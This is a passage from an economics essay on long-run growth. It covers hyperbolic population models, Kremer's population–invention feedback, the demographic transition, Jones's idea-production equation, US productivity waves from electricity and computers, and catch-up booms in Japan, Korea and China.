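N = 263 billion / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

Far from 2030 this is almost a hyperbola. Close to 2030 the 32 dominates, and N peaks at 8.23 billion and then falls as steeply as it rose. Yakovenko suggests that growth could not keep accelerating once its timescale had shrunk to about a human lifespan.

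The curve follows past population closely, but its forecast already looks wrong. The UN projects a population of 8.30 billion in July 2026, which is above the curve's maximum, and growth of 0.83% a year, whereas Yakovenko's formula gives about 0.3%. He fitted the curve to World Bank figures, which are slightly lower, but the difference is too small to matter. The formula also puts the fastest growth in the late 1990s, at around 1.6%, but growth peaked at over 2% in 1963. It predicts that population will fall to 5.8 billion by 2062, an average decline of about 1.1% a year, which is faster than Japan's today.

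The peak in 2030 is also built into the formula, which is symmetrical around the year in which the old hyperbola would have reached infinity. The United Nations (2024) instead expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

### Why more people meant faster growth

Von Foerster and his colleagues supported their formula with a loose argument about coalitions. Michael Kremer derived almost the same formula from two standard ideas in economics, that land limits population and that anyone can use an invention once it exists.

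He starts with output. Land is fixed, so output depends on technology A and the number of people N, and income per person is

y = A / N^α

This relation also governed wages in medieval England, and α again measures how steeply income falls as more people share the land.

Kremer then adds Malthus's mechanism, by which population growth cancels any rise in income. He first assumes that this happens instantly, so y never changes. N^α must therefore rise in proportion to A, so population grows 1/α times as fast as technology. Kremer regards one third as a generous estimate of α. At that value, population grows three times as fast as technology, and a doubling of A supports eight times as many people.

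The last step concerns invention. Suppose each person has the same small chance of thinking of something useful. Twice as many people then produce twice as many ideas. An idea costs no more to discover when a billion people use it than when a thousand do, so everybody benefits from all of them. The growth rate of technology is therefore gN, where g is a constant that stands for inventiveness per person. Putting the steps together gives

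growth rate of N = (g/α) × N

The percentage growth rate of population is proportional to population, which is von Foerster's result with a power of exactly 1. A steady rate of invention, independent of population, would have produced only exponential growth.

Kremer argues that the population that matters for invention is everyone who can eventually learn from one another, which over thousands of years is most of the world. This is his answer to the objection that China and India had enormous populations but few inventions in modern times. Belgium is richer than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), though it has fewer people, because Belgians have the skills and institutions to use ideas from everywhere. Kremer also accepts that poverty may make people less inventive. But in a Malthusian world, income per person stays roughly constant as population grows, so total invention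 would still rise with population.

Kremer tested the prediction on 37 periods from one million BCE to 1990. He found that annual population growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people, and that the fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin, as the model requires. The table compares the line with some of his data and with the UN projection for 2026.

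| Date | Population (millions) | Actual growth (% a year) | Growth on Kremer's line (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 0.034 | 0.003 |
| 500 BCE | 100 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 2026 | 8,301 | 0.83 | 4.3 |

The line fits well from 1500 to 1960. For the early farmers it is too low by a factor of more than ten, but this hardly affects the regression because the predicted and actual growth rates are both tiny. Ancient population figures are also very uncertain. In 2026 the population is five times what it was in 1900 but is growing at the same rate, so the line is too high by a factor of five.

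A good fit doesn't prove that population caused the acceleration. Existing ideas might have led to more new ones, with population growing as a result. Kremer argues against this. If a doubling of technology supports eight times as many people, and growth is proportional to population, then each doubling of technology must raise the growth rate eightfold. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but growth did not come close to rising eightfold. He admits that this relationship could have been different in the past, so he looked for another kind of evidence.

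### Five separated populations

Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice caps raised the seas and flooded several land bridges. For most of the next eleven thousand years, five regions had almost no contact with each other: Eurasia and Africa, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania, and the small Flinders Island near Tasmania. Kremer assumes that these regions began with similar technology and equally dense populations, so a larger territory meant more people and more potential inventors. If population drives invention, the largest region should have been the most advanced by 1500.

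Five regions ranked in the same order by technology as by initial population. Eurasia had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with the farming, cities and calendars of the Aztecs and Maya. Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even Australian tools such as the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles, and they had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, which has about 680 square kilometres of land, the last inhabitants died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 120.

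Kremer also used the model to calculate what each region's population density should have been by 1500. He chose the strength of the feedback so that the result for the Old World (Eurasia and Africa) matched the historical figure.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
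| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model roughly reproduces the near-stagnation of Australia and Tasmania, but its density for the Americas is less than a sixth of the actual figure. It matches the Old World only with a feedback more than six times as strong as the one Kremer estimated from world population. With Kremer's estimate, the Old World's density would have risen by less than a fifth in 11,500 years.

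The ranking supports the idea that more people produce more inventions, but the numbers are evidence against the simplest version of the model. Five regions are also a very small sample. A large landmass has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking even if population had no effect on invention. It is harder to explain in this way why the Tasmanians stopped making bone tools, which they had once known how to make. Such losses fit better with the view that small, isolated populations struggle to maintain their techniques.

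### How richer parents broke the loop

In this feedback loop, people produce ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. In the twentieth century, higher output stopped leading to faster population growth.

In Kremer's model, income stays constant only if population grows three times as fast as technology. When technology improves by 0.1% a year, population needs to grow by only 0.3%. When technology improves by 1% a year, population would have to grow by 3%, which is faster than world population has ever grown. Population then grows too slowly to keep income constant, and people get richer. If richer people also have fewer children, population growth must eventually fall.

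The demographic transition is the change from high death and birth rates to low ones. Deaths fall first, so population growth rises until births fall too. For example, a country with 40 births and 38 deaths a year per thousand people grows by 0.2% a year. If better food, clean water and medicine cut deaths to 15 per thousand, growth rises to 2.5%. If births then fall to 17 per thousand, growth returns to 0.2%.

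Much of the acceleration before 1963 came from the first half of this process. The economic demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that people were keeping more of their children alive, not having many more of them. He concludes that von Foerster misunderstood where population growth comes from. Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at a research institute near Vienna, is more favorable to von Foerster in Tiroler Tageszeitung. He thinks the good historical fit may reflect a real feedback, in which larger populations produced more knowledge and knowledge improved survival. The two views are compatible, because saving children was one of the main ways new knowledge increased the population. This gain could not be repeated, since further medical progress adds very little to population growth after most children survive.

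The birth rate also limited population growth, regardless of resources. With 40 births per thousand people a year, a population would grow by only 4% a year even if nobody died. The growth rate in von Foerster's equation passes 4% in 2002, so the equation would have failed around then even if parents had kept having large families.

But growth peaked at half that rate, because births fell. Richer people usually buy more of most things, so their having fewer children needs an explanation. Kremer cites one by the economists Oded Galor and David Weil, based on the value of women's time. Suppose a man could earn 100 and a woman 50, and a child takes up a fifth of the woman's working time. The child costs the couple 10 out of a possible 150, or 6.7% of their income. If both wages double, the cost is 20 out of 300, which is still 6.7%. But if the man and the woman could each earn 200, the cost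 is 40 out of 400, or 10%. So a child costs a larger share of the couple's income when women's wages rise relative to men's, but not when both rise in proportion.

Galor and Weil argue that economic growth has this effect. Machines replace physical labor more readily than mental labor, so as an economy accumulates machinery, physical strength becomes less of an advantage and women's wages rise relative to men's. Families then have fewer children, which leaves more machinery for each worker and raises women's relative wages further. In later work, they added that education raises earnings more when technology changes quickly, so parents have fewer children and spend more on each child's schooling.

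Other changes also lowered birth rates. Children had been useful on farms but were mainly an expense in cities, and contraception let women choose how many to have. According to Ediev, surveys almost everywhere now find that people want about two children. He says humanity already had a built-in regulator of population size, a "peoplo-stat".

Limits on food and space had little to do with the slowdown in population growth, which began while harvests were rising. The UN still expects about two billion more people before the peak. The economic growth that the feedback produced led parents to want fewer children, so higher output no longer led to more people. The case therefore gives little support to the idea that accelerating growth always continues until resources run out. Nor is it evidence that a different feedback would end the same way. If output paid for artificial researchers, for example,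 the feedback would not depend on people wanting children.

### The growth that remains

The other two links still work. People keep producing ideas, and ideas keep raising output. Charles Jones's equation describes what happens then:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra research effort raises progress, and it is below 1 if researchers often duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast new ideas get harder to find as A increases. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology:

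growth rate of A = δL^λ / A^β

If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n, the top of the fraction grows at λn and the bottom grows at β times the growth rate of A. When technology is growing slowly, the top grows faster than the bottom and the growth rate rises; when it is growing quickly, the reverse happens. The growth rate settles at λn/β, where the top and bottom grow at the same rate, and growth is exponential from then on.

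The same equation also fits the Malthusian past, when better technology supported more people, so n kept rising and growth accelerated. Once births no longer depend on output, technology stops driving n and the acceleration ends. Kremer estimated both exponents by assuming that technology now grows by 2% a year and population by 1%, and that the same equation must also produce the earlier hyperbolic growth. This gives λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6. One set of exponents can therefore fit both periods, though these are rough estimates from two facts.

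In this framework, steady economic growth depends on a growing number of researchers. If that number stops growing, n is zero and economic growth gradually falls toward zero. Growth that starts at a rate g halves after 1/(βg) years, which is 83 years for 2% growth with Kremer's exponents. The next table shows three paths for the number of researchers, each starting from 2% economic growth.

| Number of researchers | Growth after 50 years (% a year) | Growth after 100 years (% a year) | Technology after 100 years (start = 1) |
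|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 1% a year | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| Stays constant | 1.25 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| Shrinks by 0.5% a year | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.9 |

Growth slows faster if ideas get harder to find more quickly. With β at 2, growth falls from 2% to 1% in 25 years.

The number of researchers can keep growing long after population stops growing. If the share of people who do research quadrupled, the number of researchers could grow by 1% a year for about 140 years in a constant population. But the share can't rise forever, and population may fall. In *World Population Prospects 2024*, the United Nations estimates an 80% chance that population will peak this century, up from around 30% a decade earlier.

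If the number of researchers stays constant, technology improves ever more slowly but has no upper limit. If the number instead shrinks by 0.5% a year indefinitely, the total of future ideas is finite, and technology levels off at about 6.2 times its starting level. Growth would then fall to zero, below its rate before the acceleration.

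## Productivity waves from electricity and computers

US income per person has grown at about 2% a year for roughly 150 years. Americans adopted electric light, the car, antibiotics, the computer and the internet in that time, and none of them seems to have changed the long-run rate. Bergeaud (2024), in *The Past, Present and Future of European Productivity*, fits a trend of 2.13% a year to US income per person since 1890 and finds that income only oscillated around it. The United States was at or near the technological frontier for most of this period, so its record is the place to look for evidence that a transformative technology raises growth at the frontier.

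Jones considers two interpretations of the steady trend. New technologies may not raise the growth rate, however much they change daily life. Or growth might have slowed without them, and each great invention kept it near 2% for a while longer. Timothy Taylor writes in Conversable Economist that the whole run of inventions may have been necessary just to maintain that pace. If so, AI could be a very important technology and still leave growth at 2%, because growth would have been lower without it.

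A good fit to a straight line is weaker evidence of steady growth than it looks, because almost any series that rises tenfold in a century will lie close to some exponential trend. Bergeaud's line accounts for 98% of the variation in US income per person, but a similar line accounts for 96% in the euro area, even though output per hour there quadrupled between 1950 and 1980.

### Steady income and uneven productivity

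The next table, calculated from Bergeaud's breakdown of US growth, splits growth in income per person into three parts. Capital deepening is the contribution of having more equipment and buildings for each hour worked. All figures are percentages per year, and the first three columns add up to the fourth.

| Period | TFP | Capital deepening | Hours worked per person | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
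| 1890–1913 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| 1913–1950 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1950–1975 | 1.7 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 2.1 |
| 1975–1995 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 1995–2005 | 1.7 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 2.1 |
| 2005–2022 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

Until 2005 the last column hardly moves, while TFP growth more than doubles, falls back to its starting level and rises again. Changes in how much people worked offset these swings. Between 1913 and 1950 Americans took a large part of their productivity gains as free time, and the average worker's hours fell by about 30%. Between 1975 and 1995 productivity growth was weak, but a rising share of the population had jobs, largely because more women took paid work. That kept income per person growing at 2%.

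So it is true that no invention changed the growth rate of US income per person for long, but it isn't true of productivity, which is where the effects of technology should appear. The productivity figures also favour the view that great inventions hold off a slowdown, since TFP growth fell each time a wave had passed. After 2005 nothing offset the fall, and growth in income per person dropped below 1% a year. (That period includes a financial crisis and a pandemic, so it may understate the underlying rate.)

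### Electricity and the fifty-year delay

Economists call electricity a general purpose technology, meaning one that spreads to most industries, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. The economist Robert Gordon groups it with three other clusters of late nineteenth-century inventions: the internal combustion engine, modern chemistry, and communications such as the telephone and radio. Yet US productivity accelerated strongly only after the First World War.

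The delay was longest and clearest in factories. The first practical dynamo, a machine that turns motion into electric current, appeared in 1867, but American industry converted to electricity on a large scale only after 1914–17. The explanation in *Productivity trends from 1890 to 2012 in advanced countries* (Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat, 2014) comes from a well-known 1990 article by the historian Paul David.

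In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the motion to each machine. Owners had to place machines according to how much power each one needed, often on several floors around the same engine. Many early users of electricity replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, which gained them little. The bigger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, usually in a new single-storey building.

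That required owners to abandon old equipment and often the building too. Scrapping a steam engine or water wheel did not pay as long as it still ran well. Few architects and engineers knew how to design an electric factory, and they could learn only by building some. These obstacles had little to do with the quality of electric motors.

The combustion engine spread in the same decades. US oil consumption rose from 4.7 barrels per person in 1920 to 15.7 in 1950, and Ford's assembly line of 1913 became a model for other manufacturers. TFP growth averaged 2.5% a year from 1913 to 1950, and Bergeaud and colleagues put it at around 5% after 1933. Part of the growth after 1933 was recovery from the Great Depression, because restarting an idle factory raises output without new capital. The 1913–50 average covers both the slump and the recovery, so it is a safer measure of the wave.

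Economists can attribute only some of this growth to electricity itself. Gerben Bakker and co-authors estimate that electrification explained 28% of TFP growth in US manufacturing in the 1920s (cited in Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat, 2016, *The role of production factor quality and technology diffusion*). For whole economies, *GDP per capita and TFP in advanced countries* (Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat, 2017) finds that, across 17 countries, 1% more electricity per person goes with about 0.08% more TFP. On that basis, electricity raised US TFP by 31 percentage points between 1913 and 2010, less than a fifth of total TFP growth in those years.

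The estimate is probably too low for the early decades because it assumes that a given percentage rise in electricity use always has the same effect, even when factories were learning to use electricity better. Still, at least half of the century's productivity waves remain unexplained after Bergeaud and colleagues account for electricity, computers, schooling and the age of equipment. New management methods, assembly lines and easier finance for large firms are plausible causes of the rest, so the term "electricity wave" covers a broader change than electrification alone.

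### Why the wave ended

Gordon, who called the episode "one big wave", gives somewhat different figures in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He estimates that US TFP grew by about 0.5% a year from 1890 to 1920, 1.9% from 1920 to 1970 and 0.6% from 1970 to 1994. His rates are lower than Bergeaud's partly because he counts gains from schooling separately. He also treats 1920 to 1970 as a single period of fast growth, whereas Bergeaud and his co-authors find that US productivity growth was already slowing in the 1940s and 1950s. Both accounts show much slower growth after the early 1970s.

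The oil shock of 1973 may have contributed to the slowdown, but it can't be the main cause if the slowdown began earlier. Statistical tests find breaks in productivity trends around such shocks, but productivity growth stayed low for nine years after oil became cheap again in 1986.

Gordon argues that the wave ended because the great inventions brought changes that could happen only once. After a country has replaced horses with motor vehicles, or wired its houses and factories, it can only improve on what it has. Growth in US electricity production per person slowed from the 1970s, which fits his account. Like Holland's boom, the wave ended after a large shift in the economy was complete, though the US kept growing from its new level.

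### The computer boom of 1995 to 2004

By the 1980s many American offices had computers, but productivity growth was still weak. Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains appeared in the statistics about eight years later. The table gives annual percentage growth before, during and after the boom. The official figures, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, are rounded and measure output per hour in nonfarm businesses, so they include the effect of capital deepening.

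| Measure | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official output per hour (1973–95, 1995–2004, 2004–19) | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Bergeaud's TFP (1975–95, 1995–2005, 2005–22) | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Gordon's TFP (1970–94, 1994–2004, 2004–14) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Computers raised productivity in three ways. Chip and computer makers became much more efficient, which counts as TFP growth in their industry. This lowered equipment prices, so other firms bought more, and output per hour rose through capital deepening. Firms that used computers also became more productive by reorganising their work or benefiting from other firms' computers, for example by placing orders electronically. This last effect is the hardest to measure. Bergeaud and colleagues estimate that the use of information technology raised US TFP by 14% in total, less than half the effect they find for electricity.

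In the official figures, growth in output per hour returned to its old rate after the boom, but the gain in its level remained. Nine years of growth at 3% instead of 1.5% left output per hour about 14% higher than it would otherwise have been. TFP growth, by contrast, fell below its old rate. In Bergeaud's series, the boom put TFP about 7% above the path it would have followed at 1.0% a year, but by 2022 slower growth had almost exactly cancelled that lead.

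The boom may still have had a lasting effect, depending on what would have happened without computers. If growth would otherwise have fallen to 0.6% in 1995, the boom left TFP about 12% higher than it would have been, and the economy has kept that gain. It isn't possible to tell from the data whether growth would have fallen, and the same uncertainty lies behind the two readings of the 2% trend.

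The end of the boom has several competing explanations. In *Productivity and Potential Output before, during, and after the Great Recession* (2015), John Fernald, an economist then at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, points out that productivity growth had already fallen by the mid-2000s, so the financial crisis of 2008 did not start the slowdown. He also finds that the slowdown was concentrated in industries that made information technology or used it heavily. That is what one would expect if those industries had exhausted a set of unusually large gains, and it counts against explanations based on housing or banking.

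Gordon similarly thinks that slow growth is here to stay. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who write about the economics of digital technology, see the slowdown as a pause before computers have their full effect. Their best precedent is the dynamo, which took about 70 years from its invention to deliver its full benefits. But electricity's delay came before its great wave, whereas computers have already had one wave, so the dynamo is not quite a precedent for a second. The pause had also lasted nearly two decades before US productivity growth picked up after 2023.

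Statistics could also be missing some gains, such as those from free online services. But this would explain the slowdown only if measurement got worse after 2004, because the statistics also missed some gains during the boom. Philippe Aghion and co-authors, whose estimate Bergeaud and colleagues cite, attribute at most a sixth of the fall in productivity growth to mismeasurement.

Another explanation is that new methods began to spread more slowly between firms. Economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that productivity growth did not slow at the most productive firms, while the rest fell further behind. Software and organisation may be harder to copy than machinery, or low interest rates may have kept weak firms in business that would once have closed and released their workers. But it is difficult to explain why copying became harder at about the same time in countries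 with different levels of education and technology.

Bergeaud and colleagues regard both continued stagnation and a large new wave as possible, and calculated how fast US GDP would grow between 2015 and 2100 in each case. If TFP growth stays at the low rates seen before and after the computer boom, GDP grows by 1.5% a year. If TFP growth returns to its 1990–2005 rate and the economy also gets a boost as large as electricity's, spread over four decades, GDP grows by 3% a year. Even with a repeat of electrification, then, growth would be far slower than in the more dramatic scenarios for AI.

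### A steady rate made of temporary gains

Inventions explain the waves in productivity growth better than they explain its average rate. Charles Jones offered an explanation of the average rate in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002). During the twentieth century, the average American spent more and more years in school, and a growing share of workers in rich countries did research. Both trends should have made growth faster, so Jones asked why the growth rate had stayed about the same.

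Jones's answer uses his equation for ideas, in which technology eventually grows at λn/β, where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. A rising share of people in research can lift n above population growth, but only temporarily. Rising schooling also adds to growth only temporarily, because it makes each generation more productive than the last only while time spent in education keeps increasing.

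He used this model to break down the growth in US output per hour between 1950 and 1993 by source. Rising schooling, about four extra years per worker, accounted for roughly 30% of the growth. About half came from the rising share of people doing research in the United States and other advanced countries. Less than 20% came from population growth, the only one of these sources that could continue indefinitely.

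A simplified example shows how such an economy can look stable. Suppose λ/β is 0.4, population grows by 1% a year and the share of people in research grows by 3% a year, so the number of researchers grows by about 4%. Schooling adds 0.4 percentage points to growth.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Can it last? |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.4 | No |
| Larger share of people in research | 1.2 | No |
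| Larger population | 0.4 | As long as population grows |
| Total | 2.0 | |

As long as schooling and the research share keep rising at these rates, growth stays at exactly 2% a year, so a coming change would not be visible in the growth figures. If both stop rising at once, growth drops immediately to 1.6%. It then declines towards 0.4% because new ideas become harder to find faster than the number of researchers grows. If λ is 1, growth takes about 40 years to fall to 0.8%.

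Americans' average years of schooling are no longer rising much. The average for people over 15 rose from about 4 years in the late nineteenth century to about 13 by 2010, which Bergeaud and colleagues regard as close to a maximum. Much of the increase came from building public high schools between 1910 and 1940. Bergeaud and colleagues calculate that schooling added 0.42 percentage points a year to US growth in 1913–50, 0.38 in 1950–74 and 0.34 in 1974–90. It added very little during the computer boom.

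These contributions are smaller than Jones's 30%, but much of the gap comes from how equipment is counted. Better-educated workers produce more, and some of the extra output pays for more equipment. One more year of school raises output per hour by about 7% if that equipment counts as a result of schooling, and by 4.9% if it counts separately. The lower estimates use 4.9%. Crediting the equipment to schooling means dividing 0.38 by 0.7, which gives 0.54 points a year, a little over a quarter of growth at 2%.

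The research share can rise further. Fernald and Jones argued in 2014 that China, India and other emerging economies could keep the world's number of researchers growing fast for several decades. Jones's decomposition also depends on his model, especially the assumption that ideas get harder to find. But the same facts strongly support that assumption, since a large increase in research effort did not raise the growth rate.

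Schooling and research rose fairly smoothly, so they can't explain why TFP growth fell from 2.5% to 1.0% and then recovered to 1.7%. But their contribution to growth weakens the idea that 2% is a natural rate to which the US economy will return after any disturbance. Growth could be below 2% after a future speed-up, even if the technology behind it did no harm, because the gains from schooling and research that once supported 2% had run out.

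### Single technologies can move much faster

Individual technologies have accelerated far more sharply than the economy, and some of these accelerations have lasted. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus compared methods of computing, from hand calculation to modern computers, by the cost of doing a standard amount of work. Mechanical calculators brought only modest progress before the 1940s. Then engineers turned to electronics, and computing power per dollar began to double every two years or less. It kept growing at a fast and fairly steady rate for more than half a century, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes and engineers then fit more and more transistors on each chip.

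Computing is a clear case of progress settling at a higher rate after an acceleration. Progress stayed faster than it had been with mechanical calculators because of a succession of new components, each with room to improve when the previous one was nearing its limits.

DNA sequencing followed a different pattern. The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked how much its sequencing centres spend to read a human genome. The costs below are rounded.

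| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 to late 2007 | $95 million | $7 million | 1.6 years |
| Late 2007 to early 2012 | $7 million | $8,000 | 5 months |
| Early 2012 to 2022 | $8,000 | $500 | 2.6 years |

Around the start of 2008, the centres switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. Sequencing costs fell almost a thousandfold in just over four years. Once laboratories had made the switch, costs kept falling, but more slowly than they had before it.

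Computing and sequencing were each too small a part of the economy to raise overall growth to their own pace, as was machine spinning in early industrial Britain. Jones and Tonetti estimate that TFP in US computer and electronics manufacturing grew 12.8% a year from 1987 to 2017, compared with 1.2% for private business as a whole since 1950. An industry with TFP growth of 12.8% adds about 0.4 percentage points to annual economic growth if it accounts for 3% of output, and would add almost 4 points if it accounted for 30%.

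Computers never approached such a share. Jones and Tonetti show that the share of private-sector income paid to owners of information technology for the use of their equipment rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Firms use far more computing power than they did in 2000, but its price has fallen even faster than its use has grown. Computing did not gradually take over the economy, as modern industry did in the earlier two-sector example, because cheap calculation is a poor substitute for most other things that people want to buy or firms need to do.

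Jones estimates that unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2%, or one ordinary year of growth. That estimate covers only the present uses of software, and computers' share of income suggests that new uses have been very important. Jones and Tonetti's formal model of bottlenecks assumes that tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Under its assumptions, if computers had only become better at the jobs they already did in 2000, a thousandfold increase in computing power would have reduced their share of income to practically nothing. The share fell by less than a third, so firms must have kept moving work onto computers, fast enough to offset most of the effect of falling prices but too slowly to increase the share.

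## How long fast growth lasted in countries that caught up

Income per person in Japan grew by more than 9% a year in the 1960s, over four times the long-run US rate. Dozens of countries have had booms since 1950, when comparable national accounts begin for much of the world. These booms are the best-measured cases of growth that sped up and then slowed. According to *East Asian Growth Before and After the Crisis* (Crafts 1999), income per person rarely grows by more than about 3% a year except in countries catching up with the leaders.

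### Why catch-up growth slows down

In Robert Solow's growth model, workers produce output with machines and buildings, and each addition to this capital raises output by less than the one before. Suppose a country with a constant workforce and constant technology invests 30% of its output each year, while 5% of its capital wears out. When its capital is worth one year's output, capital grows by 25% a year. If capital earns a third of income, output grows about a third as fast, or about 8% a year. Once capital is worth three years' output, investment equals only 10% of capital, and half of it replaces what wears out. Output growth is then below 2%, and it stops when capital is worth six years' output, because all investment goes to replacement.

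A country can be short of capital because it never built much or because a war destroyed it. It can also lag in technology, and growth from copying slows in a similar way, since each method a country adopts leaves fewer to adopt. One formula approximates both processes:

growth rate = g + v × ln(y*/y)

Here y is income per person, y* is the long-run level that the country is approaching, and g is the growth rate of y*. The convergence rate v is the fraction of the gap between log y and log y* that closes each year. In the Solow model, v is labour's share of income multiplied by the sum of the rates of depreciation, population growth and technical progress. With a share of two-thirds and rates of 5%, 1% and 2%, v is about 5%. The table is for a country that starts at a quarter of its long-run level, with v at 5% and g at 2%.

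| Year | Income as a share of the long-run level (%) | Growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 43 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 60 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 73 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 89 | 2.6 |

Growth stays above 6% for 11 years and then fades, without any crisis or mistake in policy.

The postwar booms began at about this speed. Crafts reports that income in Japan rose from 20% of the US level in 1950 to 66% in 1973, and in West Germany from 45% to 79%. The gap closed by about 6% a year in Japan and 5.4% in West Germany. The match with the Solow model is partly coincidence, because the model's 5% comes from capital alone, and both countries were also adopting American methods. Crafts cites an estimate that about half of the catch-up among rich countries after 1960 came from closing the gap in TFP.

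The formula is a much less reliable guide to where catch-up ends. At its earlier pace, West Germany would have reached about 93% of US income by 1996, but it reached only 83%. Its long-run level may have been lower than that of the US. Crafts argues that this level depends on education, institutions and relations between employers and unions, which nobody can measure well enough to say in advance when a boom will end.

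### The booms by decade

The next table shows growth in income per person, in percent a year. It uses World Bank figures from three series on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis: *Constant GDP per capita for Japan*, *Constant GDP per capita for the Republic of Korea* and *Constant GDP per capita for China*. Japan's first entry stops at 1969 because its series appears to have a break in 1970.

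| Decade | Japan | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 9.3 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| 1970s | 3.2 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| 1980s | 3.9 | 8.9 | 7.7 |
| 1990s | 1.0 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| 2000s | 0.5 | 4.1 | 9.9 |
| 2010s | 0.5 | 2.2 | 6.3 |

West Germany's boom came earlier. Germany's total output grew by 8.2% a year in the 1950s, according to FRED's *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for Germany*. Crafts puts West German growth per person at 5.0% a year for 1950–73 as a whole, so the economy had probably begun to slow before the oil shock of 1973. He puts growth per person at 1.8% a year for 1973–96, but considers the shock essentially irrelevant to long-run growth.

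In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, the economists Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers (2014) used a statistical procedure to date such slowdowns. They put the end of Japan's fastest growth in 1970, South Korea's in 1991 and Taiwan's in 1994, after Taiwan's income per person had grown by 6.8% a year for 32 years. Their data end before China's slowdown. Growth in China's income per person peaked at 13.6% in 2007 and has been below 8% in every year since 2012 except 2021, when the economy rebounded from the pandemic.

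Japan's growth slowed to 3–4% in the 1970s and 1980s, as is normal late in catch-up. After 1991 it slowed again, to well below the US rate, although Japan had not fully caught up. Pritchett and Summers point out that almost nobody in 1991 expected Japan's income per person to be only 12% higher twenty years later.

Several East Asian countries also got a temporary boost from the demographic transition, which left them with fewer children to support and a large generation of workers. Crafts cites an estimate that this added 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points a year to growth in East Asia. Western Europe had been through this transition before its postwar boom, so it got no such boost.

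### The dispute over where East Asian growth came from

*The Tyranny of Numbers* (Young 1994) found that although East Asia's output growth was almost unprecedented, its TFP growth, the part of output growth not explained by extra workers and capital, was well within the range of other countries' experience. Investment had doubled, tripled or even quadrupled as a share of GDP. The finding challenged the view of many economists that East Asia owed its success to how well its governments and firms absorbed foreign technology.

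Paul Krugman brought the argument to a wide audience in *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (1994), which compared the Asian "tigers" with the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had also grown fast by mobilising resources, and it had also alarmed Western observers. Pritchett and Summers recall that Paul Samuelson, in his 1961 textbook, saw a substantial chance that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one by the 1980s. Krugman expected diminishing returns to slow the tigers' growth quite soon, because a country can raise investment from 10% to 40% of GDP only once.

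In the main reply to Young, *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia*, Hsieh (2002) measured productivity from prices instead of quantities. If capital doubles relative to output and still earns the same share of income, the return on each unit of capital must halve. But Hsieh found that the return in Singapore had stayed constant despite the huge accumulation of capital recorded in its national accounts. His estimates of TFP growth are more than 2 percentage points a year above the standard ones for Singapore, 1 point above them for Taiwan, and about the same for South Korea and Hong Kong.

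Accumulation contributed to growth in every case, but in some countries it did not fully explain it. Park and Lau (2015) divide the literature into explanations based on accumulation and explanations based on productivity, and they list one study as support for accumulation only for the years before 1986. In Germany, productivity clearly accounted for much of the growth. FRED's *Total Factor Productivity at Constant National Prices for Germany* implies that TFP grew about 4.4% a year between 1954 and 1960, much faster than in the US productivity waves.

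The dispute over the sources of the East Asian tigers' growth matters less for how long booms last than its intensity suggests, because both sources run out. Krugman was right that the tigers would slow, but the slowdown was mild enough that South Korea's income per person almost tripled between 1994 and 2024.

### How very fast growth usually ends

Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China are the famous successes, so they are a biased sample of countries that had booms. Pritchett and Summers used the Penn World Table, a set of comparable national accounts, to compare each country's growth in income per person in one decade with its growth in the next. They included all countries with enough data, up to 142.

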